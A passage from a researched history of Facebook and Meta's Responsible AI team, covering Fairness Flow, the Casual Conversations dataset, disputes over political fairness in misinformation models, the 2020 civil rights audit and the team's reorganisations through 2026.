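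Murphy and Cacace (2020) report in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* that the company then used its fairness guidelines to build test sets with a range of skin tones and both genders, which helped it improve the camera. By May 2019 the augmented reality group was applying a similar process to effects that respond to hand gestures, using training images of different skin tones in different lighting. Virtual reality engineers did the same for voice commands, using recordings of speakers of different dialects, ages and genders.

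Facebook applied its methods to real products but published few before-and-after results, so these cases do not show how much the methods helped. Neither Quiñonero Candela's account of the Indian election nor the auditors' account of the two projects gives error rates by group, and the auditors said they could not judge how effective the company's programmes were. In June, Facebook (2021) described the Portal work as an effort it was "particularly proud of" but gave no figures.

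### The Casual Conversations data set

Facebook did publish detailed results by group for a set of outside models. In April 2021 it released Casual Conversations, a collection of 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants talking without a script. According to Facebook's *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set* (2021), the dataset's makers consulted the Responsible AI team. Participants reported their own age and gender, and eight trained raters judged their skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight. Researchers could use the videos to test models but not to train them.

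*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) used 4,945 of the videos to test the five winning entries in a deepfake detection competition. Deepfakes are realistic videos made or altered by AI. All five entries had trouble identifying fake videos of people with the two darkest skin types. On one measure of precision, where a score nearer zero is better, the overall winner scored −1.4 for the lightest skin type and −3.1 for the darkest. The third-placed entry was the most consistent across age, gender and lighting.

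The data set had limits. All the participants were filmed in the United States, and three of the six points on the Fitzpatrick scale cover white skin but only one covers black skin. According to Meta, a second version recorded 11 characteristics, and participants supplied seven of them, including disability and language. Axios' *Meta releases tool to detect computer vision bias* (2023) describes a later test set, FACET, with about 50,000 people in more than 30,000 images.

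### The dispute over political fairness

Political misinformation was the hardest case for the team's approach. Hao describes a case study in the team's Fairness Flow documentation on whether a misinformation model is fair to conservatives and liberals. The team wrote that a fair model does not have to affect both sides equally. Under this standard, if conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, the model should flag a greater share of their posts, and the same applies to liberals.

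As a hypothetical example, if 6% of one side's posts and 2% of the other's were misinformation, a perfect model would flag exactly those posts. A model that flagged equal shares from both sides would have to miss some of the first side's misinformation, flag accurate posts from the second side, or both.

According to Hao, members of Joel Kaplan's policy team nevertheless demanded equal impact. After Republicans began to complain of bias in 2016, his staff reviewed how misinformation models affected groups of users with largely conservative interests. If a model affected conservatives more than liberals, the staff stopped its release and asked for changes. A former researcher told Hao that they once blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. He said the changes they wanted would have left the model with "literally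 no impact on the actual problem".

A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that it had a pattern of such behaviour. He said the cases other newspapers had reported were "all individual instances that we believe are then mischaracterized". He would not comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. MIT Technology Review corrected Hao's article, which had wrongly suggested that Kaplan used Fairness Flow, but maintained that members of his team had requested retraining in ways that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines.

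The story of the blocked model comes from a single unnamed former employee, but that person's own work went through these reviews. Many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the policy staff were not necessarily ignoring existing guidance.

The 2021 paper supports the researchers' view of how to measure fairness. Bakalar and colleagues reject removing an equal share of each group's posts regardless of what the group posts, because they consider it unworkable for content moderation. But they leave decisions about values to the product and policy levels, where Kaplan's staff had influence. The policy staff could have argued openly that mistakes about conservative posts were more harmful and asked for a higher threshold. By calling equal impact "fairness", they made the same kind of choice without having to defend it. Managers can still make such a choice when the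 paper's method is used, although the method can expose it.

### Missing data and interacting models

Engineers cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Bakalar and colleagues write that internet platforms often ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. In some cases, the team had lacked the data it needed because of privacy concerns. Estimating these characteristics would introduce many more errors, and dividing people into fixed groups can misrepresent how they see themselves.

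Hao reports, however, that every Facebook profile had about 200 "traits" attached to it, and that models estimated some of them, including race and religious leanings. This is hard to reconcile with Quiñonero Candela's statement that the company had no data on religion in India. Perhaps the traits were too unreliable for fairness tests, or the company did not allow the team to use them, but neither he nor Hao explains the discrepancy.

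The method also works best for a single yes-or-no decision. News Feed combined several models' predictions into one score, so the combined ranking might treat two groups unequally even if each model treated them equally. If one group's friends tended to share posts and another's tended to comment on them, the points Facebook gave to shares and comments could favour one group even when every prediction was accurate. Models can also affect one another over time, since the posts people see influence the clicks engineers use to train the next model. Bakalar and colleagues thought they had to measure each model separately first, but they knew of no established way to measure the fairness of such a system as a whole.

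## Responsible AI as a central team and the limits of its authority, 2020 onward

By 2020 the Society and AI Lab had a tool for measuring bias but no power to make other teams use it. That year the lab merged with a team working on data privacy to form Responsible AI (RAI). Hao gives no month for the merger, but it had probably happened by 8 July, when the civil rights auditors Murphy and Cacace used the new name in their report.

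Facebook later used the name Responsible AI for the earlier group as well. Kloumann and Tannen wrote in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (March 2021) that the company had created a Responsible AI team "several years ago". *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise says Quiñonero Candela was in charge of a Responsible AI division in 2018, although the group that existed then was SAIL.

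### Staff and reporting lines

The merged team included ethicists, social and political scientists, policy experts, AI researchers and engineers. Some had come from nonprofits and advocacy groups that worked with civil rights organisations on new technology. Kloumann was a research science manager and Jonathan Tannen a research engineering manager. A Fairness team within RAI worked with product teams on how to define and measure fairness in each case.

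Quiñonero Candela was Distinguished Technical Lead for Responsible AI, and Rachad Alao was the engineering director. According to the copy of Quiñonero Candela's profile in Stackforce, he led the technical strategy for fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Hao calls him the team's leader, but an undated AI Council biography, *Rachad Alao*, describes Alao as leading the company's responsible AI effort. Their titles suggest that Quiñonero Candela set the technical direction while Alao managed the engineers.

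Facebook does not appear to have published the team's headcount or the reporting line between the team and Pesenti. The company was generally reticent about such figures. When Turck asked in 2020 whether FAIR still had 300 researchers, Pesenti replied that the company did not share the number, though he accepted it as a rough guide. DeepLearning.AI's account lists RAI in 2022 as one of four teams in the central AI division, alongside FAIR, but the listing does not indicate the team's size.

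### How the team reached products

RAI depended on product teams choosing to use its tools or ask for its advice. In July 2020, its guidelines and Fairness Flow were voluntary. Murphy and Cacace add that they were not yet available to every team and that engineers had used them only a limited number of times.

This is hard to reconcile with Kloumann's statement at F8 in 2018 that any engineer could already use Fairness Flow. Perhaps the team had rebuilt the tool since then, or perhaps engineers could open it but got no help using it. By March 2021, Kloumann and Tannen again described it as available to product teams across Facebook. They also wrote that it could analyse only some types of model, and that deciding what to do about a result required ethicists and research into the particular product.

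In December 2019 the company began piloting fairness consultations. A product team that suspected a fairness, bias or privacy problem could contact a small core group of employees with more expertise. The group had a set of questions to help product teams spot such problems. After discussing the case, it offered advice or referred the team to specialists in law, policy, ethics or machine learning. The product team then continued on its own or kept working with the Responsible AI team. Facebook also wanted to learn from the pilot what product teams asked about and where it needed more expertise.

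This arrangement was weak because someone on the product team had to suspect a problem first. Engineers who had never compared their model's accuracy between groups might have had nothing to bring to a consultation. Teams that did ask were free to ignore the answer.

Goals were a stronger tool, because employees' performance reviews and pay depended on completing their projects. Facebook reported that by June 2021 RAI had developed a framework for judging how mature a product's fairness work was. Product teams inside the AI organisation were beginning to include it in their goals, and the company aimed "eventually" to require similar goals everywhere else.

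The new goals applied only within the AI organisation, and most of Facebook's machine-learning engineers worked outside it. But some product teams inside it worked on recommendations, advertising and content moderation, so the goals could have affected important models.

### The Privacy, Integrity and Responsible Innovation teams

Several other central groups at Facebook dealt with harm to users. The Integrity teams enforced the company's content rules, and the Privacy team led data protection work. Responsible Innovation ran workshops and office hours where product teams could think through the risks of a new product early in its design, whether or not it used AI. *Breadth & depth* (Stewart, 2021), an article on the company's Responsible Innovation efforts, covers virtual and augmented reality as well as Facebook's existing apps. RAI focused on how engineers built, tested and documented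 machine-learning models.

Unlike fairness, privacy was subject to a compulsory check. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over claims that it had shared users' data without their consent. Under the settlement, it had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. An independent assessor would examine the privacy programme and report to a committee of the board.

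Facebook made fairness one of the eight expectations that guided these privacy reviews, so a reviewer could presumably raise it. But the company did not say that a model had to pass a bias test before launch.

### The civil rights audit

Laura Murphy, a civil rights and civil liberties specialist, led an audit of Facebook with a team from the law firm Relman Colfax under Megan Cacace. The audit began in May 2018 at the urging of civil rights groups and members of Congress, and Facebook cooperated voluntarily. Murphy and Cacace had a broader view of the company than most outsiders, but their audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app. The sixth chapter of the final report, published in July 2020, was about algorithmic bias.

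Much of that chapter relays what Facebook told the auditors. Besides the tools and consultations, the company described its work with outside bodies such as the Partnership on AI and its attempts to recruit a more diverse AI staff. Those attempts included a four-month deep learning course at Georgia Tech, which Facebook staff helped teach to more than 250 graduate students.

The auditors credited Facebook with setting up a dedicated team and trying out ways to find bias. They could not say whether any of the pilots worked, because the pilots were too new and Facebook had not given the auditors full access to the details.

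The auditors wrote that checks for fairness "must be mandatory (not voluntary) and company-wide". They said that every team building models should be required to follow guidance on good practice and should have training on bias, starting when new employees joined. The company should also regularly test the models it already had. The auditors approved of having a central team but thought that fairness should be every team's responsibility.

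Their main reason was that algorithms work out of sight. A biased model can disadvantage a group for a long time before anyone notices, unless the company has a system for detecting the bias. Voluntary consultation is badly suited to this problem because the people who most need it may not know anything is wrong.

A single compulsory test for bias across the whole company would probably have been unworkable in 2020. Experts had not agreed on a measure of bias that suited every kind of model, and many tests required sensitive data, such as users' race, that Facebook was reluctant to collect or estimate. Fairness Flow also did not work on every model.

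The auditors replied that Facebook should not wait for a consensus "that may never come". It could already require teams to use inclusive data sets and examine the assumptions behind their models. This seems right, because a company can require engineers to look for bias and record what they find without prescribing one formula for fairness.

Eight months later, Hao found that testing was still "largely optional". Facebook did not require it of any team working directly on News Feed, advertising or other products, and nobody enforced the guidance on which definition of fairness to use. Pay still depended partly on engagement and growth. RAI never became the hub with the power to stop projects that SAIL's early members had hoped for, though Joel Kaplan's policy staff reportedly had that power.

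### The dispute over misinformation

Hao's larger complaint was about what the team worked on. She began interviewing Quiñonero Candela in 2020 and wanted to know what his team was doing about misinformation and hate speech. She writes that each time she raised these topics, he and Ari Entin, the company's AI communications director, dropped or redirected her requests and wanted to talk about bias instead.

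She concluded that RAI had never had a mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. After reading a full list of integrity projects that Facebook gave her, she concluded that no other team had one either. Chris Cox's task force on polarisation had proposed some changes, such as recommending a more diverse range of groups, and acknowledged that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals did not go ahead, and the task force disbanded.

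Some outside experts shared her surprise. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Parity advised firms on using AI responsibly, read the team's documentation and found it odd that it discussed fairness and inclusivity but not "the very real issues happening today".

In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts attracted more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. He proposed using models to detect this borderline content and rank it lower in News Feed. Some teams must therefore have been working on the distribution of such posts, so Hao's claim that nobody had the mandate needs a narrower reading.

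On that reading, Facebook added penalties to the ranking but did not change its objective. A false post likely to attract many comments would still start with a high score, and it would drop only if a separate model classified it as harmful. Hao points out that such models need thousands or even millions of examples of a new kind of content before they can filter it out. A new rumour could spread widely in the meantime.

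A Facebook spokesperson told her that no single team handled the effect of ranking on misinformation "because that's not how the company operates". Teams with the relevant expertise each dealt with it in their own part of the platform.

Schroepfer had given a different account of how the company operated when Hao asked him earlier why he had created a central RAI team instead of directing existing teams to do the work. He said it was "best practice" to set up a dedicated team when an area was important, urgent and not yet well defined. He added that product teams would take on more of the work as the area matured, but the company would still need a central team to keep up with the latest methods.

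Hao treats the two answers as opposites, but they could be consistent if Facebook considered misinformation a mature area that product teams already understood. Schroepfer, however, thought that even a mature area needed a central team, and on Hao's evidence no central team was working on how recommendations spread misinformation. His argument for having RAI was also a good reason to give this problem to RAI or a similar team.

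Quiñonero Candela offered a more modest defence when Hao last spoke to him, a month after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He said that ranking and misinformation were the job of other teams and that it was "not feasible" for RAI to study everything. He also thought that people often blamed AI unfairly, since users would spread lies with or without it. When Hao asked whether the algorithms had made no difference, he said he did not know.

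His point about capacity is reasonable for a team that already had thousands of models to check, but it does not explain why bias came first, a choice that went back to the September 2018 meeting with Zuckerberg. A wider mandate alone would not have been enough either, because a proposal to make News Feed less inflammatory would still have had to pass the engagement test, and RAI could not overrule the teams that applied it.

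The team's checks on the civic classifier in India supported the search for election misinformation, although they did not change which posts the ranking models promoted. Hao therefore overstates her case when she calls the team's work "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation.

### The five pillars

On 22 June 2021, three months after Hao's article, Facebook announced that it had organised its responsible AI work around five pillars: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. The pillars cover much more than bias. Facebook based them largely on principles from a European Commission expert group and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so they were not necessarily a response to Hao. The Commission had also proposed its first AI regulation that April.

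The pillars covered work across the company, and only part of it belonged to RAI. Under robustness, for example, an AI Red Team attacked Facebook's moderation systems to find weaknesses. RAI was working with product teams on model cards, which are short standard documents describing a model, but a separate equity team at Instagram had made the most progress. That team planned to have cards for all of Instagram's models by the end of 2022.

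The announcement did address content ranking, under transparency and control. Facebook promised to explain more about how News Feed ranked posts and pointed to settings that let users favour certain friends or turn off personalised ranking. These measures gave users more choice but did not commit the company to changing what its models optimised for.

RAI had also begun to develop a way to assess the impact of AI systems, which Facebook hoped would complement its existing pre-launch reviews. This was the closest of the team's projects to the hub that SAIL's members had imagined. The company did not say that a bad assessment could stop a product.

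### Departures and dispersal

Quiñonero Candela, who had already announced his departure, left in September 2021. He wanted to put his family first, Paul reports in *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade*. In his farewell post, he wrote that Responsible AI was "never fully defined and never done" but had become one of the core groups in the AI organisation. Alao later went to Google, then returned to Meta to lead trust and safety for generative AI.

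The AI organisation itself lasted less than a year after Quiñonero Candela's departure. On 2 June 2022 Meta (2022) announced that it would return control of its AI systems to the product groups. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that centralisation had helped in some areas but made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. Pesenti, who had drawn up the plan, would leave that month. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) adds that product teams were already doing a growing share of the machine-learning work.

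The teams that worked on recommendations, advertising and moderation moved to product engineering, and FAIR moved to the research division of Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality group. RAI joined Social Impact, which, according to DeepLearning.AI, built tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms. Bosworth gave no reason for placing RAI there. RAI had the same difficulty he had described in getting its work into products, but it did not join one of the groups that ran ranking or ads. It was also no longer in the same organisation as the product teams that had begun to adopt its fairness goals.

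Fortune (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that Meta had disbanded Responsible Innovation while cutting costs. RAI continued, and in January 2023 Meta (2023) still credited a cross-disciplinary team with driving its responsible AI efforts. The past year's work included reducing bias in ad delivery, which the housing settlement by then legally required.

In November 2023 Meta split up the RAI team, moving most members to generative AI products and others to infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team To Focus More On Generative AI*, which cites The Information. By 2026 a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs was testing the company's most advanced models, and it signed Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) with an AI security team. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which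 guides these tests, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not bias. In October 2026 Gold reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of staff it had hired from an AI safety start-up four months earlier, although a spokesperson said the lab was still focused on safety and alignment.
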